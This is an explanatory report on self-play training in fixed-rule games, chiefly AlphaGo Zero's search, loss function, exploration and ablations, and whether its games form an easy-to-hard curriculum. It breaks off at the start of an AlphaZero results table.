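# Superhuman Self-Play in Games with Fixed Rules

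## Self-play under fixed rules: the terms and the question

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games it plays against itself or copies of itself. The rules determine who won each game, training adjusts the program based on the results, and the adjusted program plays the next batch. Researchers have used the method since the 1950s. It became widely known in 2017, when the London company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by self-play, starting from random moves and using no human games, and became stronger than any human. A successor did the same in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The rules and the win condition stayed the same throughout, but the training games changed as the programs improved, because better players produce different games.

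### The games

Chess, shogi and Go are turn-based games for two players. They are *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side wins the other loses, and they have *perfect information*, meaning that both players see the whole position. Poker lacks perfect information because players hide their cards. None of the three games involves chance, so every position has a definite result under perfect play, which one could work out with unlimited time. Researchers have proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, as Plaat (2020) recounts in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs. But checkers has only about 10^18 positions. Chess has roughly 10^47 and Go 10^170, so both human and machine players have to rely on estimates in those games.

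In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a board that normally has 19 lines each way. Stones do not move once placed. The empty points directly beside a stone, or beside a string of connected stones, are its liberties, and the opponent captures the string by occupying the last of them. A player may not fill the last liberty of her own string unless the move captures something. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is therefore permanently safe, or alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group is dead if live enemy stones surround it and it cannot make two eyes. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and they then remove any dead groups without having to capture them. The British Go Association's *How to Play* gives a player one point for each empty point inside her territory and one for each prisoner,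 and gives White about seven points for moving second. Under another common method, area scoring, a player counts her stones on the board plus the empty points that only her stones reach.

### Policy, value and search

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each legal move in any position. On an empty Go board, for example, a policy might put 24 per cent on one particular point near each corner and spread the remaining 4 per cent over the rest of the board. A *value* is an estimate of the final result from a position. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a value of 0.6 means that the player to move is expected to win four games in five. Current programs compute both with a neural network, which is a formula with millions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.

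The network can pick moves on its own, in which case the player is called the *raw network*, or it can guide a *search* through possible continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), which introduced AlphaGo Zero, describes the search that program used, Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy gives the move and N is its number of *visits*, the earlier simulations that passed through it. The bonus shrinks as visits increase, so the search starts with moves to which the policy gives high probability and gradually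 shifts towards moves with high average values. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and that value is added to the average for every move along the path.

The program then chooses its move according to the visits. If 1,200 of 1,600 simulations went through one move, that move gets a probability of 75 per cent at the simplest setting. Silver and colleagues found that these search probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the network's own policy does. A step that turns a policy into a stronger one is called a *policy improvement*.

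### Measuring strength

*Elo* ratings turn the results of games into a scale on which only the differences between ratings matter. A 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games, or odds of three to one. Each further 200 points multiplies the odds by about three, so a 400-point lead means winning nine games in ten.

Such a scale puts every player on a single line, but some sets of results do not fit on one. Results are *non-transitive* when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. For example, if one rock-paper-scissors player always shows rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, each beats one rival and loses to the other. All three therefore get the same rating, and the ratings predict even contests although the outcome of each is certain.

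Game theorists use a different standard. *ApproxED* (2023) repeats the usual definition of a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players show each sign a third of the time. A player's *exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against that player than against perfect play. If someone shows rock half the time and the other two signs a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always shows paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a point per game.

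Elo reflects a player's results against the opponents it happened to meet, while exploitability reflects how it would do against the opponent best able to beat it, so a player may do very well on one measure and badly on the other. Exploitability is also much harder to measure, because it requires finding the best response to the player. Nobody can do that exactly in a game the size of Go, and training an opponent to beat the player gives only a lower bound. Strong but imperfect Go players can't necessarily be ranked in a single order from weaker to stronger, even though perfect play exists and nothing beats it.

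### What stays fixed and what moves

Descriptions of self-play often run together the objective, the learning algorithm and the training distribution. It helps to keep them apart.

The *objective* is the win condition. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described in 1959 an IBM computer program that learned to evaluate positions partly by playing itself. Samuel fixed the sign of one term, the advantage in pieces, by hand. With that sign reversed, he noted, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving pieces away. He counted the sign as in effect one of the instructions that define the machine's task, and self-play could not have corrected it.

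The *learning algorithm* is the procedure people write before training starts. It consists of the network's design, the rule for adjusting its weights, the form of the search and the number of simulations. Some settings, such as the size of each adjustment, change during a run on a schedule that people also choose.

The *training distribution* is the mix of positions and games a learner trains on, and how often each occurs. Plaat describes the loop that produces it in programs like AlphaGo Zero. The current network uses search to play a batch of games against itself. The program stores each position together with the move chosen there and the eventual result. Training then adjusts the network to predict those moves and results better, and the adjusted network plays the next batch. Of the three things distinguished here, only the training distribution changes, although the network's weights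 also change, as they do in any learning.

Self-play changes the opponent but not the rules or the win condition, and this report counts the opponent as part of the training distribution. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes self-play as a sequence of objectives, which can seem to contradict this. The paper writes φ(v, w) for how well player v does against player w. With w fixed, doing well against w is an objective for v. Self-play replaces the current player with one that does better against it, then tries to beat the replacement, so each new opponent gives a new objective. The function φ, which contains the rules and the win condition, stays the same throughout, and only the opponent put into it changes.

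Self-play sits between two other kinds of learning. A program that trains on a collection of recorded human games has a fixed objective, a fixed algorithm and a fixed data distribution, since the games don't change as the program improves. Silver and colleagues suggest that such data may limit how well the program can perform. In other systems, the goal keeps changing. Novelty search, for instance, rewards a system for behaviour unlike what it has produced before, so the target shifts with every success, and Balduzzi and colleagues point out that no single fixed objective can replace it. In self-play, the program generates its own training data, but the rules of the game fix what counts as winning.

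### The claim that the games run from easy to hard

Games against oneself are usually considered good training material because they form a curriculum. According to Plaat, the network begins against an opponent with "just as little knowledge" as itself, so the early lessons are easy, and the opponent then improves in step with the learner. He holds that this ordering shortens training and raises the final strength. The survey *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) calls the curriculum self-generated because the opponent is the learner's environment and gets tougher as the learner improves.

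The Elo formula helps explain why a learner benefits from an equally matched opponent. If results follow the formula and p is the chance of winning, the effect of a small gain in strength on p is proportional to p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when the players are equal, and falls to about 0.01, a twenty-fifth as much, with an 800-point gap. When the opponent is far weaker or far stronger, the learner gets nearly the same result whatever it does, so the results hardly distinguish good changes from bad. A one-player puzzle has no opponent to match the learner's level. *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021) deals with a box-pushing puzzle in which an untrained network working on a hard instance never solves it and so never gets a positive signal, which means somebody has to arrange easier instances first.

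*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) provides more direct evidence on the claim, from a card game. One type of learner trained against its current self, against saved earlier versions of itself, or only against a fixed strategy called Smart. When tested against Smart, it won 32.5 per cent of the time after training against its current self, 29.9 per cent after training only against Smart, and 28.8 per cent after training against its earlier versions. It is a little surprising that training against the test opponent helped less than training against its current self, and this result favours the curriculum account. However, the gaps are small, and because all the test opponents were fixed strategies, the experiment does not show how exploitable the learners are.

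A copy of a player is as strong as the player by construction, but the games in self-play do not necessarily get harder in a useful order. In rock-paper-scissors, a self-play learner that starts with rock finds that paper beats rock, then that scissors beats paper, then that rock beats scissors. Each step is an improvement against an equally matched opponent, yet after three steps the learner is back where it began. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that a player that beats its latest version must also beat the earlier ones.

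AlphaGo Zero learned in days, while its predecessor had taken months. Plaat attributes this speed to the curriculum, but DeepMind had changed the network and the search at the same time, so the speed does not settle the question either. The later Go programs and their opponents provide a better test.

### Checkers and backgammon before Go

Samuel's checkers program already had most of the ingredients. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of 16 features, chosen from a list of 38 that Samuel had drawn up. It played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed during a game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. After three failures, the program changed Alpha's scoring drastically, because small improvements could lead it into a dead end. After eight or ten hours of machine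 time, the program could play better than Samuel. A later version learned largely from published games, but Samuel admits in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), that even players below master level found its limitations and steered it into positions that it played very badly.

TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, came much closer to the best humans. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network for backgammon that chose the moves for both sides. After each move, it adjusted its estimate of the result towards its next estimate, and at the end of the game it used the actual result. It started from random weights, and its early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Given only the raw position, a network trained on 200,000 games of self-play roughly equalled Neurogammon,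 Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games using hand-made features. When Tesauro added those features to the self-taught network, it played far better than Neurogammon, and a later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Its analysis also persuaded tournament players to give up an opening move that experts had favoured for 30 years.

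The strongest version of TD-Gammon benefited from both human knowledge and dice. Tesauro thought that the dice forced the program into a wide variety of positions. He warned that in a game without chance, self-play might keep to a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well enough against itself. He also noticed that the network learned simple ideas first, such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces, and subtler ones later. Some of this progression may come from the network rather than from the easy-to-hard curriculum of an improving opponent, since he observed that networks trained on fixed examples often learn in the same order.

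Go has no dice, and AlphaGo Zero used no expert features, yet it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) call the program its own teacher, which is puzzling because it began with random moves. This puzzle has since become part of a wider argument about whether a closed system can improve itself. People supplied the rules, a search procedure, a network design and a great deal of computation, but no human games. What, then, produces the skill?

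## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go from games against itself

AlphaGo Zero trains by repeating one cycle of search, self-play and adjustment. The cycle is simple enough to work through by hand, and the arithmetic begins to show where the skill comes from.

### The network and the search

The network takes a position and returns a policy p and a value v. The policy consists of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value lies between −1 and +1.

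David Silver and colleagues gave the network each position as 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. Eight grids mark the current player's stones now and at each of the previous seven steps, another eight mark the opponent's stones at the same steps, and the last records which colour is to play. The network needs the history because Go forbids repeating an earlier position, and the colour because White gets extra points for moving second. In an online question-and-answer session in October 2017, Silver added that recent moves hint at which part of the board the opponent considers important.

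The grids then pass through 20 or 40 *residual blocks*. Each block applies two layers of 256 small pattern detectors across the whole board, then adds the result to the block's input. The design came from image recognition, and adding the input back makes very deep networks easier to train.

To choose a move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each following the moves with the highest Q + U, average value plus bonus. In full, the bonus is

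U = c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

P is the move's *prior*, the probability the policy assigns to it, and ΣN is the sum of the visit counts N over all moves in that position. The constant c sets how widely the search spreads. An unvisited move's bonus grows with the square root of ΣN, so it keeps increasing as the search visits other moves.

Silver and colleagues do not give the value of c. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), who rebuilt the method at Facebook, report in *ELF OpenGo* that they tried c values of 0.5, 1.5 and 5, and that 1.5 gave the strongest player. If c is too low, the search leaves too many moves unexamined, and if it is too high, the simulations spread across so many moves that few of them look far ahead.

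Take a position with two plausible moves, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2. After 32 simulations, A has 30 visits and an average value of 0.10, while B has 2 visits and an average of 0.05. With c at 1.5, the scores are:

- A: 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.8 × √32 / 31 ≈ 0.32
- B: 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.2 × √32 / 3 ≈ 0.62

The next simulation therefore goes through B, even though A has the higher prior and the higher average. If B's average stayed at 0.05, the search would go through B four times in a row and then return to A. B keeps getting visits only if the positions that follow it turn out to be good.

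Suppose they do, and the 1,600 simulations end with 400 through A and 1,200 through B. By then the bonuses have shrunk to about 0.12 for A and 0.01 for B. The search tends to keep the two scores level, so B's average must be roughly 0.11 higher than A's. The network had given A four times the probability of B, but the search ended up favouring B.

### What the network learns from each game

The program plays both sides in this way until both pass, one side resigns, or the game reaches 722 moves. It then scores the game by the rules. For every position it stores two training targets. The policy target π is each move's share of the visits, which in the example is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The value target z is the result of the game for the player whose turn it was, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

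Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets:

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference (z − v)² penalises a wrong estimate of the result. The middle term, the cross-entropy −π·log p, is large when the network gives low probability to moves that the search visited often. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant, 0.0001, which is unrelated to the c in the search formula. This term discourages the network from memorising particular games.

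In the same example, suppose the network's value was 0.1 and the player to move went on to win, so that z = 1. The value part of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy part is −0.25 × ln 0.8 − 0.75 × ln 0.2, or about 1.26. The loss before the penalty on the weights is therefore about 2.07. Nearly all of the policy part comes from B, because the network gave that move too low a probability, and the adjustment raises B's probability and lowers A's. A network that matched the search exactly would still have a policy loss of 0.56, because the target is spread over two moves.

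The result of a single game is a noisy label for a position, since a player may win from a lost position because the opponent blundered 100 moves later. This noise largely cancels over millions of games, because the squared error is smallest when v equals the average result over similar positions. A game of 200 moves gives the network 200 search distributions to imitate but only one win or loss, which is at most one bit of information.

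Each adjustment uses 2,048 positions, which the program draws at random from the most recent 500,000 games.

### Keeping the games varied

If AlphaGo Zero always played its most-visited move, its games would hardly differ and the network would train on only a narrow range of positions. AlphaGo Zero uses two methods to vary its games.

The program picks each move with a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the number of times the search visited the move and τ is the *temperature*. If the search visited move B three times as often as move A, then at τ = 1 the program would play A a quarter of the time and B three quarters. At τ = 0.5 the odds become 1 to 9, and as τ approaches zero it always plays B. Silver and colleagues set τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game and close to zero after that, so that the openings vary and the program plays the rest of the game as strongly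 as it can. Tian and colleagues point out that Silver's paper leaves unclear whether the same drop applies to the stored policy targets, and they kept their own targets at τ = 1 throughout.

The other device adds random noise to the priors at the root of the search, which is the current board position. Each prior p becomes 0.75p + 0.25η, where the values of η are random shares that add up to 1. Silver and colleagues drew the shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of the total on about a dozen moves and almost none on the rest.

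Without noise, a move with a small enough prior may never be visited. An unvisited move starts with Q = 0, so after 1,600 simulations with c at 1.5, its score is 60 times its prior. If the leading move has an average value of 0.3, any move with a prior below about 0.005 is never visited. If a move with a prior of 0.001 draws a tenth of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.026, and it gets its first visit after roughly a hundred simulations. The search then evaluates the move as usual and gives it few more visits if it is bad.

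It is not clear how much the root noise matters. David Silver said the right kind of exploration was important to keep training from getting stuck. But Thomas Anthony, who had developed a very similar algorithm called Expert Iteration, wrote in Silver's session that his version learned stably without any root noise. Both may be right, because a program can learn stably without noise and still end up weaker than it would have with it.

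AlphaGo Zero resigns when its estimated chance of winning falls below a threshold, which saves computation. To check the threshold, the program plays a tenth of its games to the end regardless, and it keeps the share of resigned games that it could have won below 5 per cent. Tian and colleagues note that resignation also shifts the training distribution towards openings and middle games, since the program no longer plays out hopeless endings. Early in their own run, the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the stored games became less varied. They responded by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins.

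### The test for a new best player

After every 1,000 adjustments, the current network plays 400 games against the best network so far. It takes over producing training games only if it wins more than 55 per cent of them. This margin guards against luck, since an equally strong network would pass only about 2 per cent of the time. A 55 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, so a new network can be only slightly stronger than the one it replaces. The selected network then plays 25,000 games against itself, which replace the oldest 5 per cent of the 500,000 stored games.

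The test compares a new player only with its immediate predecessor, so it would not show whether the new player had started losing to older ones. It also turned out to be unnecessary. Tian and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch for 12 hours each, one with the test and one without it, and the one without it won 100 games to 0. They attribute this to faster self-play. Without the test, machines did not have to wait for one another or throw away unfinished games, which made self-play more than five times as fast on their hardware.

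### Search as policy improvement

The cycle works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network that guides it. The search uses the same network to evaluate positions, but it evaluates many of them, and some are much easier to judge than the one on the board. Suppose the network rates move A too highly because it does not account for a reply that captures ten stones four moves later. Simulations through A will eventually reach the position after the capture, where the network only has to recognise that ten stones are gone. The low values from those simulations then lower A's average value. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores the position by the rules instead of estimating its value.

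Silver and colleagues describe the procedure as a form of *policy iteration*, a classic method that alternates between estimating how well a policy performs and improving it. In AlphaGo Zero, search produces the improved policy, and the results of games between players using search provide the estimate. The network is then trained to predict both, which brings its initial guess closer to the search's result. The next search starts from this better guess and can look further along important lines of play.

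At the start of training, the network's outputs are random, and the scoring rule is the only source of correct information. Tian and colleagues write that with a random network, the search also behaves randomly except in the last few moves, where the actual score decides the winner. They expected knowledge to spread backwards from there, one stretch of the game at a time.

The search also seems to explain why AlphaGo Zero learned steadily. Researchers had expected deep networks trained purely by self-play to forget what they had learned or cycle without improving, and earlier systems had often kept old versions as opponents to prevent this. AlphaGo Zero kept none, yet David Silver and colleagues report smooth progress. Silver argued that the search greatly improves the policy before each adjustment, whereas other methods make small changes that can undo previous gains.

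Anthony gave a more detailed account. A learner without lookahead may learn to steer towards a position because its opponent handles it badly, and only later learn that the position was never good. With search, the program examines the position as it approaches and finds the better defence first. Anthony also ruled out the rival explanation that the large store of old games keeps training stable, because his algorithm remained stable when he rebuilt the data from scratch every round.

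This fits the rock-paper-scissors example, where a learner that only responds to its last opponent cycles through the three moves. In Go, players take turns and see the whole board, so a search can find a counter to a plan before the program commits to it. But a search of 1,600 simulations covers only a tiny part of the game, and the argument guarantees nothing about positions that neither the network nor the search has explored.

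### The two runs and the matches

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights. The shorter run used a network of 20 blocks, lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The longer run used a network of 40 blocks, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games.

DeepMind did not say how many machines played these games, so Tian and colleagues call the total amount of computation unknown. DeepMind's paper does allow a rough estimate for the shorter run. Each move took about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing 4.9 million games one after another would take about 12 years, so around 1,500 games must have been in progress at any moment. At that game length, the run used about 1.6 trillion simulations. Facebook's version used 2,000 graphics processors and reached superhuman strength after nine days.

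The 20-block program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours per side. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The 40-block program later won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

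None of these opponents was human. DeepMind had ended AlphaGo's public matches that May, so the case that AlphaGo Zero outplayed every human rests on its wins against programs that had done so. The case is strong, but those programs were closely related to AlphaGo Zero, and David Silver warned that a program trained by self-play is "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself". Facebook's reimplementation offers some independent support. An early version of it, trained with a mixture of AlphaGo Zero's method and its successor's, won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, who had no time limit.

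The same caution applies to ratings. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui, the European champion, and Lee Sedol in their calculations because ratings from self-play alone would have been unrealistically high. Tian and colleagues show how this inflation arises. They rated a series of networks by comparing each with the one before, and the same networks got higher ratings when the comparisons were 25,000 adjustments apart than when they were 50,000 apart. When they instead compared each network with a mixture of all the others, they found a loss of skill between 300,000 and 400,000 adjustments that did not appear in the Elo curve.

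AlphaGo Zero's play developed in recognisable stages during training. At first it might open a game on the corner point, about the worst place on the board. After three hours it chased captures like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had the basics of territory, influence and the life and death of groups, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several fights going on at once. It found many *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. The editor's summary accompanying Silver and colleagues' paper suggests that some principles of Go are therefore universal and don't depend on human habits.

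AlphaGo Zero learned *ladders* surprisingly late. In a ladder, one player chases a string that has a single liberty left. Each time the string extends, it gains a second liberty and the chaser takes one away again, so the two zigzag across the board. The string dies if it reaches the edge, but may escape if it meets a friendly stone. Human beginners learn this in their first lessons. David Silver said that AlphaGo Zero still occasionally played out losing ladders across the whole board when it already understood the rest of the game at a sophisticated level, although the finished program read all the important ones correctly. Facebook's version never fully mastered ladders.

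### What each part contributed

DeepMind's comparisons separate some of the ingredients. To test the effect of human data, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves from games on KGS, an online Go server used mostly by amateurs. On a separate collection of professional games, it predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves, against 49.0 per cent for the 20-block self-taught network and 51.3 per cent for the 40-block one. It also played better at first. Yet the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (A sentence in the preprint has this the other way round, but its table is clear.)

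Predicting human moves and playing well are different skills, because a network that imitates people also learns to imitate their mistakes. Tian and colleagues also saw this difference when their network's agreement with professional moves levelled off at about 46 per cent early in training, but its play kept improving for a long time afterwards.

The comparison is imperfect, however. The KGS network learned from the single move that a person had played in each position, while AlphaGo Zero learned from the spread of search visits over all moves, which contains more information. The KGS network also did not go on to train by self-play. The experiment therefore shows that imitating amateurs is not enough, but not whether human games would have been a useful starting point.

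AlphaGo Master doesn't settle that question, because its use of human games wasn't its only difference from AlphaGo Zero. Master started from human games and then used Zero's learning algorithm, search and type of network. It was weaker, at 4,858 Elo against 5,185, but it also kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made input features and *rollouts*, quick games that a simple policy plays to the end to help judge a position.

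| Player | Elo | Human games in training | Hand-made features | Rollouts | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, 2015) | 3,144 | yes | yes | yes | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | 3,739 | yes | yes | yes | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | 4,858 | yes, to begin with | yes | yes | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 5,185 | no | no | no | 4 TPUs |
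| The same, raw network | 3,055 | no | no | no | no search |

Master and AlphaGo Zero differ in three of these columns, and the size of the network and the length of training may have differed too. Any of these differences could account for the 327-point gap. To isolate the effect of human data, DeepMind would have had to train AlphaGo Zero again starting from human games, with nothing else changed.

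The network's design greatly affected playing strength. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games and combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older type of network with residual blocks added more than 600 Elo. Using one network for both policy and value, instead of AlphaGo Lee's two, added about another 600. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results. Silver and colleagues attributed its advantage partly to faster computation, but more to having to learn a single representation of the position that serves both purposes.

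Together these changes add about 1,200 points, equivalent to thousand-to-one odds of winning, with the data and the search held constant. The whole gap between AlphaGo Lee and the 40-block AlphaGo Zero is 1,446 points. The figures come from different comparisons and needn't add up, but they suggest that better network design explains much of the improvement that seems to come from replacing human data with self-play. Silver and Hassabis instead credit the change of algorithm with making the system much more powerful and efficient. When asked why the 2017 version needed only a tenth of the computing power of AlphaGo Lee, their colleague Julian Schrittwieser mainly credited the combined network, which was both better trained and better designed.

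Search makes a still larger difference to playing strength. The raw network rated 3,055, and the same network with search rated 5,185. The formula turns this 2,130-point gap into odds of about 200,000 to one, which shouldn't be taken literally, but the effect is clearly huge. Even without search, the network rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 processors, so it should win more than a third of their games.

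The raw network learned its policy by imitating searches, so search contributed to its 3,055 points as well as to the 2,130 points added by searching during play. A training error at Facebook gives some idea of how much this imitation matters. Tian and colleagues accidentally gave the policy part of the loss 1/362 of its proper weight, so their network learned mostly from the results of games. It reached the level of a good amateur and then hardly improved.

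By the end of training, the network still had not learned everything that search could add. When Tian and colleagues doubled the simulations for their final network, it gained about 200 Elo. With twice the search, the program won 80 to 90 per cent of its games as White but only 55 to 75 per cent as Black, and the benefit of doubling for Black shrank towards nothing as the total number of simulations rose.

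### Did the games have to run from easy to hard?

Plaat supports the curriculum account by arguing that a network training on unsorted expert games has to get from no knowledge to expert play in one step. He cites theoretical work by Weinshall and colleagues, who found that an ordered curriculum speeds up learning, especially at the start.

The comparison of network designs incidentally tests part of this. The four networks started from random weights and trained on the last 2 million games of an earlier 72-hour run, rather than on games they played themselves as they improved. If that run produced 4.9 million games at a steady rate, all of these came after the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, so the training data included no beginner's games. Even so, the network with AlphaGo Zero's design was about 1,200 Elo stronger than the one with AlphaGo Lee's, so it must have learned much more than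 the rudiments.

This suggests that AlphaGo Zero needed the curriculum only to produce its data. Nobody can collect 2 million games by a superhuman player until such a player exists, and self-play creates one by improving on weaker players. Once the games exist, a new network can apparently learn from them without going through the early stages. This is an inference from an experiment that DeepMind designed for another purpose. A direct test would be to train a network only on the late games, give it the same amount of training as the player that produced them, and have the two play a match.

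Some other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper on the later program KataGo, describes larger networks that trained on games played by smaller ones and then replaced them. David Silver also remarked that a program can reach a surprisingly high level by learning from human games alone. Those games are not ordered by difficulty.

A network that starts as a beginner may be able to learn from expert games because they contain many easy positions. With three moves left, or with one side 50 points ahead, the winner is obvious regardless of who is playing. Tian and colleagues think the network probably learns the easy positions quickly, and training then concentrates on the difficult ones because they produce the remaining errors. In that case, a fixed set of games would provide its own curriculum, from easy positions to difficult ones.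 This would fit Tesauro's observation about backgammon networks trained on fixed examples.

Self-play also orders its training only loosely from easy to hard. AlphaGo Zero draws its training positions at random from 500,000 games, which in Facebook's version typically came from more than 25 successive networks. Plaat recognises this and says the ordering holds only on a larger scale, from one round to the next. Difficulty also depends on the learner. A ladder is easy for a person, who can follow the repeating pattern with one finger, but hard for a network built from small local detectors.

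Tian and colleagues expected knowledge to spread backward from the endgame to the opening. To test this, they measured how often their network agreed with a strong one at different stages of the game. Agreement on moves 1 to 60 did lag at first, which they traced partly to early overfitting, but agreement on moves 61 to 120 and 121 to 180 improved at almost the same rate.

West, Maire and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, found that a curriculum designed by people can speed up learning from self-play. They note that AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, learns from the entire game at all times. They trained a similar player on endgames first and gradually extended the training towards earlier positions. It learned faster than the same kind of player without a curriculum. So the order of examples can affect the speed of learning, as Plaat says, but the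 order that self-play generates is not the best one.

### What people supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into the program, which is also what somebody would have to replace to apply it to another game:

1. The program has the complete rules. It uses them to list legal moves, to work out the position after each move in the search, and to score finished games.
2. It scores training games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a precise version of area scoring. Human scoring methods don't give a definite answer if play stops before the borders are settled. Matches used the Chinese rules.
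3. The input is a 19 by 19 image, and the network's design fits that grid.
4. The program exploits the symmetry of the board. Rotations and reflections give eight equivalent versions of each position, and training and search use all of them. The input also shows each position from the side of the player to move, since the colours are interchangeable apart from White's extra points.

The list of Go knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero is short. For example, it omits a rule used in all earlier Go programs that forbade moves filling in the player's own eyes. Such moves are nearly always disastrous, and AlphaGo Zero had to learn this for itself. The symmetry on the list may not be essential either, since Anthony's algorithm learned stably without it.

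AlphaGo Zero applies the rules of Go thousands of times for every move it makes, and they always give the correct resulting position. A system that had to learn the effects of its moves from experience would face a harder problem.

The list covers knowledge of Go but not the choice of settings. DeepMind tuned the search settings for playing strength, using a network from a preliminary run. It used Gaussian process optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of settings already tried and uses it to choose the next ones. Before the 40-day run, the team tuned the search again with the network from the three-day run. Each network started from random weights, but its search settings drew on earlier training. People also set the schedule that lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001, making adjustments to the network smaller, and took many other settings from work on image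 recognition.

Plaat reports that groups trying to reproduce AlphaGo Zero spent much of their time tuning such settings, because the paper does not always explain the values it gives. DeepMind also had to experiment. David Silver said that the team's first attempts to learn entirely from self-play were "quite unstable", and that they ran many experiments before arriving at the published algorithm.

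## AlphaZero and MuZero: the same method with less supplied by people

AlphaGo Zero used little built-in knowledge of Go, but it played only that game. DeepMind's next two programs needed less from people. AlphaZero played chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings for all three, and MuZero searched ahead without being able to apply the rules to the moves it was considering.

### What AlphaZero dropped and what it kept

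*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a 2017 preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, introduced AlphaZero. Their fuller account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, appeared in *Science* in December 2018 and reported new training runs for Go and new matches in all three games.

AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board in both training and search. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward and castling differs on the two sides. AlphaZero does not use symmetry in any game, including Go, where it would still be valid.

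DeepMind also removed the test for a new best player. AlphaZero continually trains a single network and always uses the latest weights to play the next games. Facebook's experiment suggests that dropping the test is an advantage.

The third change is that AlphaZero uses one set of settings for all three games, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search settings came from an optimiser run on Go. The preprint lists one exception, the random noise at the root of the search, which DeepMind scaled to the typical number of legal moves. The noise parameter is 0.3 in chess, 0.15 in shogi and 0.03 in Go. The *Science* paper adds a second exception, the learning-rate schedule.

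AlphaZero also has to allow for draws, which AlphaGo Zero could ignore. It estimates the expected result, counting a draw as 0, so a value of 0 can mean that a draw is certain or that a win and a loss are equally likely.

The rest of the method stayed much the same: random initial weights, one network for policy and value, the same loss, and a tree search that applies the exact rules. DeepMind reduced the search in training from 1,600 simulations per move to 800. It kept the network of small local pattern detectors, which suits chess less well than Go because a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

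People still had to describe each game to the network. A Go position takes 17 grids, a chess position 119 and a shogi position 362. The chess grids include the right to castle, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress, because these affect which moves are legal or when the game is drawn. The network's output for chess covers 64 squares to move from and 73 ways to move, or 4,672 combinations. When Silver and colleagues replaced this move encoding with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

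### Training and match results

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, adjusting it 700,000 times and using 4,096 positions each time. In both papers, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play the training games.

| Game | Training games, 2017 | Training time, 2017 | Training time, 2018 | Match result, 2017 | Match result, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
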